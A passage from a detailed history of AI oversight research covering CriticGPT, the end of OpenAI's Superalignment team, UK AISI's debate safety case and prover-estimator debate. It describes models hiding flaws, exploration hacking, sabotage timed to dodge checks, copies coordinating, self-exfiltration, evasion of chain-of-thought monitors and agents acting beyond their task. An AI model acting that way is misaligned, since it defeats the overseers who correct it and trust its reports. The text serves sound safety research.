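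McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, but accuracy rose smoothly with model size. The worry a listener had raised with Leike, that tampering leaves marks, therefore matters more for larger critique models than for the ones the team trained.

They also gave users a way to choose between thorough and cautious critiques. For each answer, the system generated 28 candidates and picked the one with the highest

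reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ sets how much credit a critique gets for length. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and comments on two passages, while another scores 0.4 and comments on five. With λ at 0.1, the first wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the second wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

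### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals. When contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, they preferred the model's to the human one more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself.

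The second result is probably the better guide to normal use, because the planted bugs resembled the ones CriticGPT had trained on. But the test contained only bugs a person had already noticed. The contractors comparing the critiques also saw a description of the bug, which nobody has when judging new work.

McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' poor results mainly to their writing fewer comments, and secondly to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. They thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the model. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, also caught far more planted bugs than the reviewers did, so part of CriticGPT's lead came from being a GPT-4 model. The extra training also helped a lot, and the team estimated that getting the same improvement from a bigger model alone would take about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training.

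CriticGPT's main weakness was that it often invented bugs, less than ChatGPT did but much more than people did. To see whether a person could correct this, the researchers gave some reviewers a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. These reviewers' critiques were much more thorough than those of people working alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial complaints.

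How reviewers used the comments explains this pattern. They often deleted suggestions or left them unchanged, but less often added their own, so they worked mainly as a filter. Filtering helps against false alarms, but for oversight the more dangerous error is a serious flaw that the assistant leaves out, and this arrangement gives little reason to expect the reviewer to find it.

CriticGPT also did better outside programming than its training would suggest. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people rechecked the answer with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they lowered the rating substantially. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without help did so 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT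 had flagged. But flagging answers is also useful, since a company cannot recheck everything.

McAleese and colleagues did not go on to train ChatGPT on the assisted judgements, which would have been expensive. Saunders and colleagues had stopped at the same point in 2022. McAleese's team assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, and warned that a critique model might also introduce consistent biases. They called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and did not know whether it would work for later steps.

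### A critic with no opponent

Irving's team had described debate in 2022 as agents that critique themselves. In the Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues similarly suggested that future systems might use debate, "where agents present arguments for and against their previous outputs", to help people judge them. Within two years, McAleese and Trebacz, who were joint first authors of the Sparrow paper, had built a model that argues against answers so that people can judge them better. They seem to have brought the idea with them to OpenAI.

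The published record suggests that CriticGPT drew more on earlier OpenAI work than on DeepMind's. McAleese and colleagues named Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study, which OpenAI published three months before Sparrow came out, as their closest predecessor. They cited debate and recursive reward modelling as earlier proposals for oversight, but did not cite GopherCite or Sparrow. If debate influenced CriticGPT, that influence could have come from within OpenAI, because Saunders had worked on the company's debates between people.

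Unlike debate, CriticGPT only criticizes. No second model defends the code or is rewarded for exposing an invented bug, so the person has to do both. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that a single critique might be much weaker than a debate, in which debaters can explain a problem to the judge over several exchanges. Irving had also expected debaters to ask the judge questions, which CriticGPT does not do.

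The stronger resemblance is in technique. GopherCite had to quote its sources word for word in a fixed format, as CriticGPT has to quote the code it criticises, and both use a reward model to choose the best of many attempts. Sparrow's raters judged each rule separately and tried to make the model break one rule at a time, much as CriticGPT's contractors scored several qualities separately and looked for bugs the model would miss. McAleese and Trebacz may well have brought these methods with them, but none was unique to DeepMind, and OpenAI's web-browsing model had also supported its answers with quotations. The evidence fits researchers bringing skills to an agenda that OpenAI already had.

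### Two other bets by the same team

Superalignment was also testing whether a model could learn to do better than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Leike lists among his selected publications, Collin Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of a human supervisor, training GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, and on language tasks it reached roughly the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when the researchers also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. The method worked much less well for training reward models.

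"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" depended on models generalising well, which Irving and Dario Amodei had disagreed about at OpenAI years earlier. Burns and colleagues asked how much a poor judge would matter, whereas oversight research tries to improve the judge. Of the paper's twelve authors, only Leike had come from DeepMind's alignment work.

McAleese did contribute to the other project, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. In some rounds the strong model had to be helpful, and in others it had to write a wrong solution that would fool the checker. Over the course of training, people judging under time limits got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. The deceptive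 role makes this method closer to debate than CriticGPT is, but the helpful and deceptive roles never respond to each other.

### May 2024

On 14 May 2024, Ilya Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike resigned within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). The team had already lost several people that year. Saunders had left, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, for leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, had resigned in April after losing confidence in the company.

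Leike explained his decision on X three days later. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. By then Wired had reported that OpenAI was disbanding Superalignment, ten months into a four-year plan.

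The dispute over computing power concerned OpenAI's promise to give the team 20% of what it had secured by July 2023. Fortune reported the following week, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and never came close to providing the promised share. OpenAI has not published how much the team used, so outsiders cannot check this. The promise had no public schedule, so OpenAI could in principle have kept it by providing most of the share late in the four years, but that would have been a poor way to run research that depends on large experiments from the start.

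OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later agreed publicly with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally and was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He had been on the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023 and had rarely appeared in public since, so his farewell message is weak evidence about conditions inside the team.

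OpenAI spread the remaining staff among its other research groups and put co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. He said he was leaving to focus on alignment and do more research himself, not because he lacked support at OpenAI. His account contradicts Leike's, although Schulman had led the work for only a few months and may have had different needs. That month, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, had left.

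Leike had gone to Anthropic before Schulman. He says his team there studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, and lists its topics as scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). All of these except jailbreak resistance were central to Superalignment. In his case the agenda does seem to have moved with him, probably because he joined as a leader at a company whose founders already shared his concerns. Schulman also worked on scalable oversight at Anthropic, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*. But he left after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, which Menick joined at the same time.

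### From CriticGPT to code review

Trebacz stayed at OpenAI, where work on critique continued mainly as a product for programmers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), by Trebacz, Arnesen and colleagues, describes an automated reviewer for code written by people or by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but had been designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. CriticGPT was given a short piece of code, whereas the new reviewer can search a whole project and run programs to check suspected bugs, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

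The priorities changed too. CriticGPT's makers had not known how to weigh thoroughness against false alarms. The new team put accuracy first, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted to report the findings with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take up 60 minutes of the developer's time later, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the reviewer is 90% sure, the comment saves 54 − 10 − 2 = 42 minutes on average. If the reviewer is only 20% sure, the result is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so it should not comment. But a flaw that would take up 600 minutes is worth reporting even at 20%, because the comment saves 94 minutes on average. The rule can therefore handle rare disasters only if the reviewer correctly judges how much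 harm they would do. This is difficult in the case that most concerned Leike, where a model hides a flaw and makes it look minor.

Trebacz and colleagues reported that by October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 sets of proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It also reviewed every set proposed inside the company. Developers changed the code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. The researchers took this to mean the reviewer was similarly effective on Codex's work. The gap might reflect worse comments on Codex's changes, or developers taking less care over code they did not write.

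They also tested Leike's assumption that checking is easier than doing. The reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs using only a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. But when it had less time to think, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. People had already confirmed all the bugs in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well the reviewer finds flaws that people would not recognise. The reviewer and the writer are also the same underlying model, as in Saunders and colleagues' study, so they may share blind spots, or the writer may learn what the reviewer tends to miss.

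In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trebacz (2025) called this work scalable oversight. She said developers' reactions could provide extra training signals for recursive reward modelling, so Leike's term was still in use at OpenAI eighteen months after he left. However, OpenAI does not seem to have published an experiment that takes the recursion further than its 2021 work on book summaries did.

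Trebacz also described how hard it can be for people to judge the reviewer's comments. More than once she had dismissed a comment on her own code as wrong, then found after an hour of close study that it was right. An outside rater without her knowledge of the code or an hour to study it would probably have marked the comment as a mistake, and a reward model trained on that judgement would have learned to penalize comments like it.

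### OpenAI's priorities in 2026

Glaese is now the most senior of the former DeepMind researchers. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Glaese as vice president of research and safety, The Next Web reported. She was already head of alignment, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the change would give safety work an earlier role in decisions about models. Critics objected that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a release.

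OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AI benefit everyone, and the team had seven employees when the company disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web described the team as Superalignment's successor, but it had a different job. No single team seems to have taken over Superalignment's whole programme.

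In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked (Pachocki, 2026). Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If developers never reward or punish those steps, a model has no direct reason to hide bad intentions there, and a monitor can read them. This differs from critique, which looks for errors in the finished work. A person still has to trust the monitor, and Pachocki wrote that the method was becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, are getting better at controlling what they write in it, and can solve more problems without writing anything down.

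AI also does much of the judging in training. Pachocki explained that one model usually assesses whether another's actions fit a written set of principles and rewards it accordingly. This resembles Sparrow's rules, with an AI system replacing the human rater. He said the method works well on average but depends on whether training covered the right situations. His example was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, earlier that year. The agents kept to a rule against deceiving people but did other things clearly outside their task. Irving's story about Sparrow's poems describes the same kind of failure in a much weaker model.

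Pachocki did not mention debate, critique models or recursive reward modelling. He did make an automated AI researcher a priority, along with using it to work on alignment. Using AI for alignment research was the third part of the plan that Leike, Schulman and Wu had published in 2022. The term "scalable oversight" is still used at lower levels of the company. MATS lists it first among the interests of Ollie Matthews, who joined OpenAI's alignment team from the UK institute.

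OpenAI has also begun to rely more on outside checks, and two people from its early debate work have returned to help provide them. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, the evaluation group Beth Barnes founded, was among four organisations that would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

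## Geoffrey Irving's move to the UK AI Security Institute

Irving has said much more about this move than about the one to DeepMind. In his 2024 essay for the institute, he explained that he took a government job because safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because he wanted governments to understand the risks while that research continued. He thought every existing approach had conceptual or experimental hurdles to clear before anyone could rely on it, many of them known for years. He expected researchers to find good solutions if they had enough time.

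His other reason was that too few people worked on coordination. He wrote that most people at AI companies mean well, but competition pushes them to put speed ahead of caution, and governments can help them choose safer actions together. He thought senior researchers were even scarcer in technical work close to policy than in the companies' safety teams. He discussed the decision with many people, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

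The move was also a personal relief for Irving. Safety work inside a company speeds up AI as well as making it safer, a risk he had acknowledged when he spoke to Filan in 2022. He thought the benefits outweighed this risk in many cases, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

When Irving started in April 2024, the institute's main work was evaluations. While deciding whether to join, he had asked what he would do there if others were already handling evaluations. Someone replied "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. At first he spent most of his time on safety cases about loss of control, which are arguments that an AI system will not escape its operators' control. A developer can argue that a weak model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, but for a strong model the argument has to be about what the model would try to do. He recalled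 in *Reflections on AISI* that safety cases took up about 80% of his technical advising at the start. By the end, alignment took about 20%, and he split the rest among most of the institute's research teams.

He also advised officials, and in his first few days he checked the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made around a summit in South Korea in May 2024.

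He had expected advice of this kind to replace technical safety research, because he thought most such research belonged inside the AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI* he blamed this mistake on his years there, and added that shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink" keep the companies' safety strategies within a narrow range, which may not be enough. He was about to found an independent research organisation when he wrote this, so he had an interest in the conclusion. But his work at the institute gives it some support, because the debate theory he continued there needed no frontier model.

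### How debate came back

Irving and his colleagues started a Safety Case Team at the AI Security Institute shortly after he arrived, and later split it into several teams because different risks call for different work. AI companies broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have defences that the institute can try to break. They disagree widely about whether a model could escape human control. When the institute began research on AI control, no company had any defences against this, so its researchers simulated some and had one team attack what another had built. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. The institute had even less to test in alignment, which concerns what a model is trying to do. It went on to hire for separate teams on safeguards, control and alignment.

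Irving was publishing on debate again before the Alignment Team had published anything. "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments", which he wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen of DeepMind, came out in June 2024, two months after he started at the institute. For most of the next year, the posts he signed on the forum LessWrong were about other subjects, such as control and interpretability. Six posts on alignment followed between 7 May and 26 June 2025, nearly all about debate or the problems it raises.

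Irving's move explains this change better than the general interest in scalable oversight does. The institute (UK AISI) was mainly a testing body before he joined, he was an author of its first work on debate, and in a 2025 job advert it described him as leading the Alignment Team's research. His colleagues also shaped the work. Jacob Pfau co-wrote most of the team's posts that spring, and Marie Buhl and Benjamin Hilton had already been writing about safety cases.

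The team set out its plan in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team: Research Agenda*. It would take a promising proposal for aligning AI, write the safety case a company relying on that proposal would need, and mark every place where evidence was missing. It expected many of the gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, so it could find experts who had never worked on alignment and pay them to solve those problems in parallel. This approach suits a small government team without frontier models of its own.

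The team began with honesty, because many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people. Honesty is also easier to define than most other goals, and an honest system could tell its users whether a plan would be harmful. The team also looked for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a stated property if it has enough resources, such as training time and good human data. The team thought that experiments on current models might provide too little evidence about future ones, and that fully verifying a neural network mathematically might be too hard.

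According to the agenda, this was still far off. Theory at the time predicted that obfuscated arguments would prevent debate from making systems even approximately honest. Even if someone solved that problem, a guarantee would still allow a small fraction of failures. Learning theory usually treats such failures as random, but a capable model might choose where to fail.

One reader commented that he did not expect debate to work, but was glad it led the team to problems whose solutions would be useful anyway. A team member agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate.

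### A safety case with its gaps marked

The institute published its worked example the next day. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another copy runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours on a task that would take people a week or two, then send back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as faked data or false conclusions.

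This is very close to the automated researcher that Leike's team at OpenAI had planned to build. Buhl and colleagues set out four claims that a company would have to support before it could trust one.

**The model has learned to play the debate game well**, meaning that neither debater could earn much more by playing differently. If further training brings smaller and smaller gains, the debaters' strategies have probably stabilized, but they may have stabilized on poor play. Buhl and colleagues were most worried about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One possible test is to stop training one debater and keep training its opponent. If the first debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back.

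Nobody has shown that this test or any other is reliable, and Buhl and colleagues called this a major gap. They described their claim that exploration hacking is the main way for training to go wrong as "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence blank.

Nobody can directly check that playing debate well means giving correct answers, because people need debate where they cannot check answers themselves. Buhl and colleagues therefore compared debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each end point. The company would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, which could never be run in practice. It would also have to argue that the process is mostly right, which is harder.

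Some truths have no step-by-step argument behind them, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail. Some falsehoods can look well argued. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, as in the trick with "weight" that the OpenAI group encountered in 2019. Judges who see only the end points would miss the change in meaning. That group's remedy was cross-examination, which the protocol in the sketch does not include.

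The judges can also be wrong. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but biases that most people share do not. A company could test its judges on questions with known answers, for example in mathematics, though people may have different weaknesses on questions that nobody can verify. A reader of the agenda objected that any human error looks systematic if you study it closely enough. A member of the UK AISI team replied by proposing to assume only that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions. The debate rules could then make the system report uncertainty whenever mistakes on that many questions could change the answer. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

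The comparison with the imaginary process also depends on stability, the condition that small errors in the parts of an argument do not overturn the whole. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that real arguments meet this condition, and left that space blank too.

**The model will not get worse once it is in use.** The company would keep training the model throughout, holding a debate about every answer and action. This is the simplest claim to support, although the company would have to show that it had set up the training properly and updated the model often enough.

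**Occasional errors cannot cause a disaster.** Suppose that sabotaging a research paper takes ten bad actions, and that 1% of the 200 actions in a 12-hour run are bad. The model then averages two bad actions per run, too few for sabotage. But it could keep the same average by behaving perfectly in 19 runs and taking 40 bad actions in the twentieth, unless retraining stopped it partway through. Buhl and colleagues relied on resetting the data centre to prevent planning across runs. They admitted that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating, since each could work out what the others would do.

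Buhl and colleagues worked out this last claim only for sabotage through research papers. Malicious code and a model that copies itself out of the data centre would need similar arguments. The claim also fails wherever a few errors could do great harm, which they thought was probably true of the most dangerous systems. The sketch may still be useful for early systems doing alignment research in a sealed data centre, where single errors could matter little. They judged that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

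### Prover-estimator debate

The sketch relied on a debate protocol that Irving had not yet published. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presented the protocol that June. Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras worked at DeepMind, while Irving was at the institute. The three had written the doubly-efficient debate paper together in 2023, when all of them were at DeepMind. Work on debate theory therefore continued at both organisations after Irving's move, and the institute's most important theoretical result was a joint one.

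The protocol tries to stop liars from winning with obfuscated arguments. In the 2018 version of debate, one player split a claim into parts and the opponent chose a part to attack, so an honest opponent who could not find the flaw lost. In the new version the players have different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely he thinks each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

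1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's estimate agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. A random draw from these probabilities marks each smaller claim true or false, and the result implies that the larger claim is true or false.
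4. Alice wins points from Bob if his earlier estimate missed this result in the direction she named, and loses points if it missed in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with more points at stake.
6. In the last round a human judge decides whether the final small claim is true, and the players compare Bob's estimate with the verdict.

Alice's reward in each round is

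w × s × (v − p),

where *p* is Bob's probability for the claim under discussion and *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The sign *s* is +1 if Alice said that Bob's estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. The weight *w* grows from round to round and reaches 1 at the end. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

An example with the number 10,403 shows how this changes the game. Suppose that Alice lies and claims it is prime. Neither she nor Bob can find the factors, but Bob knows from a quick test that it is not prime, so he gives her claim a 0% chance of being true. Alice splits the possible divisors from 2 to 101 into ten blocks of ten numbers and claims that no block contains a divisor. One of these claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks a block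 and splits it into single numbers. Bob gives each number a 99% chance of not being a divisor.

Finally, the judge does one division. If Alice has picked 7 and said that Bob's estimate was too low, she is right and wins 0.01 points. If she has picked 101, which is a divisor, she loses 0.99. If she picks at random from the 100 numbers, she wins 0.01 points 99 times for every time she loses 0.99, so she breaks even on average. Bob's estimates are also consistent from round to round, so she gains no points along the way. She could come out ahead only if she had some idea of where the factor was. Under the old rules, the honest player's chance of finding the lie in this example was about 1 in 100.

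Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob, not enormously more powerful than she is, whose probabilities she cannot on average distinguish from the truth. Bob only has to be suitably unsure. He can do this without finding the flaw or fully understanding the argument, just as a code reviewer who cannot see a bug may doubt a program until its author supplies good tests.

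### The price of letting Bob be unsure

Bob can abuse this freedom. If Alice correctly says that 10,399 is prime, Bob can lie and give exactly the same estimates as before.

| Claim | Bob's estimate | Truth | Bob's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,399 is prime | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| No number in Alice's chosen block divides it | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| Alice's chosen number does not divide it | 99% | 100% | 1 point |

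Bob starts out completely wrong, but he spreads his error over so many small claims that the judge catches him by a margin of only one percentage point. Alice receives a reward of 0.01 for telling the truth against a flat denial. With a 600-digit number, her reward would be too small for any training process to detect. Bob behaved identically in the two debates, though he was honest in one and dishonest in the other, and the protocol cannot distinguish the two when an argument has this form.

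Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that honesty is rewarded therefore applies only when Alice has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the larger claim changes is at most ρ × ε. In the prime-number argument, a single divisor refutes the larger claim, so ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk. That makes ρ 10, the highest possible value for an argument with ten parts.

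Evidence that accumulates is more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies find this. Someone would have to overturn two of the eight to make the claim false. If they chose the two at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being overturned, and the claim would certainly fall. A 25% risk to each part produces a 100% risk to the whole, so ρ is 4, even though the argument has 12 parts.

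ρ largely determines how much training is needed. If the players split claims *d* times, developers need roughly ρ^d debates before the rewards give them a useful signal. For three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is about 64 debates. In an ordinary recursive debate, where the opponent attacks a part at random, the signal would depend on all 12 parts and developers would need about 1,728 debates.

A developer could also use Alice's average reward to gauge her honesty. If Alice always argues truthfully and stably, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) per debate. If she is right on 90% of questions and Bob is strong enough, she gets at most 90% of that amount, plus a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. If her average fell below the honest minimum, the developer would know that training had not succeeded.

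Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement. Because human judgements are imprecise, people should distrust any conclusion that depends on combining many of them exactly right. A mathematical proof is unstable in this sense, since one false step ruins it, so the researchers suggested that debaters might instead submit such arguments to a proof checker such as Lean. When Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it. This is safe but unhelpful, and nobody yet knows how many questions in AI research have stable arguments.

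### What the theorem leaves unproved

The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no usable way to find him. It constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which take an exponential amount of computation to find. It is an open question whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob.

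The guarantee also allows Bob to be very large. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor grows eightfold with each additional claim and is already about 69 billion for the 12 studies. It is an upper limit, and a real Bob might be far smaller, but the theory alone guarantees an estimator of practical size only for arguments that split into very few parts at a time.

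The protocol takes the judge's verdict in the last round as correct, so it inherits every bias that judges share. The results hold on average over many questions, and any single debate can still go wrong. An honest Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim that might come up, which is a strong requirement for a system whose best judgements are hunches. The 2018 design let each debater answer the other, but here Bob makes no arguments and replies only with a number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported no experiments, and they hoped that later protocols could let both debaters argue again.

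The first version of the proof also contained a mistake. It defined stability using the probability of each smaller claim given the others, and the main theorem did not hold under this definition. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley, with Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found the error and fixed it by using the plain probability of each claim instead. They became co-authors, and the corrected version is dated July 2026, more than a year after the first. The safety case relied on this proof, so it had lacked theoretical support for longer than its writers knew. But the repair was the kind of work the Alignment Team wanted, in which outside theorists solve a well-defined part of an alignment problem. The Alignment Project does not seem to have funded it, as the acknowledgements credit a Coefficient Giving grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and an American research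 institute.

### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund its plan to recruit experts from other fields. The project started with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, which was large for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest charitable funder of such research, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Irving used the launch to repeat one of his reasons for joining the institute, that progress on alignment was too slow.

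UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants, so roughly one application in 13 succeeded. The projects were spread over eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. New funders had by then raised the total to £27 million. If all of it went to these 60 grants, the average would be about £450,000, within the project's range of £50,000 to £1 million.

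The call for proposals shows Irving's influence. *Computational Complexity Theory*, one of its research areas, opens with debate and lists ten problems for applicants, nine of which name prover-estimator debate. The problems range from narrow ones, such as removing one of the factors from the bound on Bob's size, to ambitious ones, such as bringing back counterarguments without bringing back obfuscated ones. A few concerned the definition of stability that Chen, Li and Xun later replaced. Debate is also among the priorities in another research area, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*. UK AISI acknowledged the imbalance and explained that the call was most detailed where its own teams and their collaborators had been working. In statements to UK AISI, two of the project's expert advisers, Shafi Goldwasser of UC Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, endorsed its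 search for provable guarantees.

It is much less clear how many of the grants went to this kind of work. The announcement names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the 60 projects, but does not count the grants in each, so it gives no share for debate or complexity theory. None of the three projects it describes is about debate:

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This is the closest of the three to debate. Bengio is also one of the project's advisers.
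- **Rules and incentives.** The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are studying how to design incentives and information for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution.

The examples were chosen to illustrate the range of the portfolio, so they are weak evidence of how common debate projects are in it. But they suggest that the fund became broader than the agenda that led to it.

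OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. It explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that frontier laboratories are best placed for research that needs their models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of useful work. It also wanted to support ideas that would matter if today's dominant methods turned out not to scale. Irving made nearly the same argument a few months later when he left the institute. OpenAI had no reason to flatter independent researchers, so its agreement makes his change of mind more persuasive.

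Mia Glaese, who spoke for OpenAI in the government's announcement of the funding, had been a joint first author of the Sparrow paper on Irving's team at DeepMind. She said that the hardest problems needed independent teams testing different assumptions. The funding raises a question about independence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help to pay for research grants run by a body that tests frontier models. OpenAI said that it had no influence on which projects were selected and that its money only let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted.

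The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have happened. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason. Irving was leaving by then, but nothing published connects his departure with the decision.

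The Alignment Team's interests had also begun to shift. The posts Pfau signed in 2026, before he too left, were about the motives of AI models and the difficulty of automating alignment research, and included no new work on debate. The 2025 agenda had already listed automated alignment as the next topic after honesty, on the grounds that an honest AI doing research can still be wrong.

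## DeepMind's oversight research after both had left

Irving's old group at DeepMind, the Scalable Alignment Team, merged with Rohin Shah's Alignment Team to form the AGI Safety and Alignment Team under Shah. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind said only that the new team "evolved out of" the other two. The date of the merger does not seem to be public. The teams were still separate in DeepMind's 2022 notice and had merged by August 2024, so it is unclear whether the merger was related to Irving's departure in December 2023.

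A subteam of the new group took up debate, Irving's subject. Jonah Brown-Cohen continued the theoretical work, partly with Irving, and Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel led a large set of experiments. Shane Legg, who worked with Leike on the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons and the 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling, was also still at DeepMind and is the team's executive sponsor.

### Three bets in 2024

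In August 2024, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reviewed the team's previous 18 months and named its three big bets: amplified oversight, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and "frontier safety", which includes testing whether models could cause a catastrophe. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in the period when Irving left, although some of the recruits worked on frontier safety.

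Shah, Farquhar and Dragan used the term "amplified oversight" instead of "scalable oversight" because "scalable" can suggest supervising a huge number of cases, as a monitor does. They meant supervising a single case almost as well as someone who fully understood why the AI system had acted as it did. They also doubted that this would be enough, because a system supervised perfectly in training might still behave badly in situations unlike its training. Irving had earlier had the same worry about generalisation.

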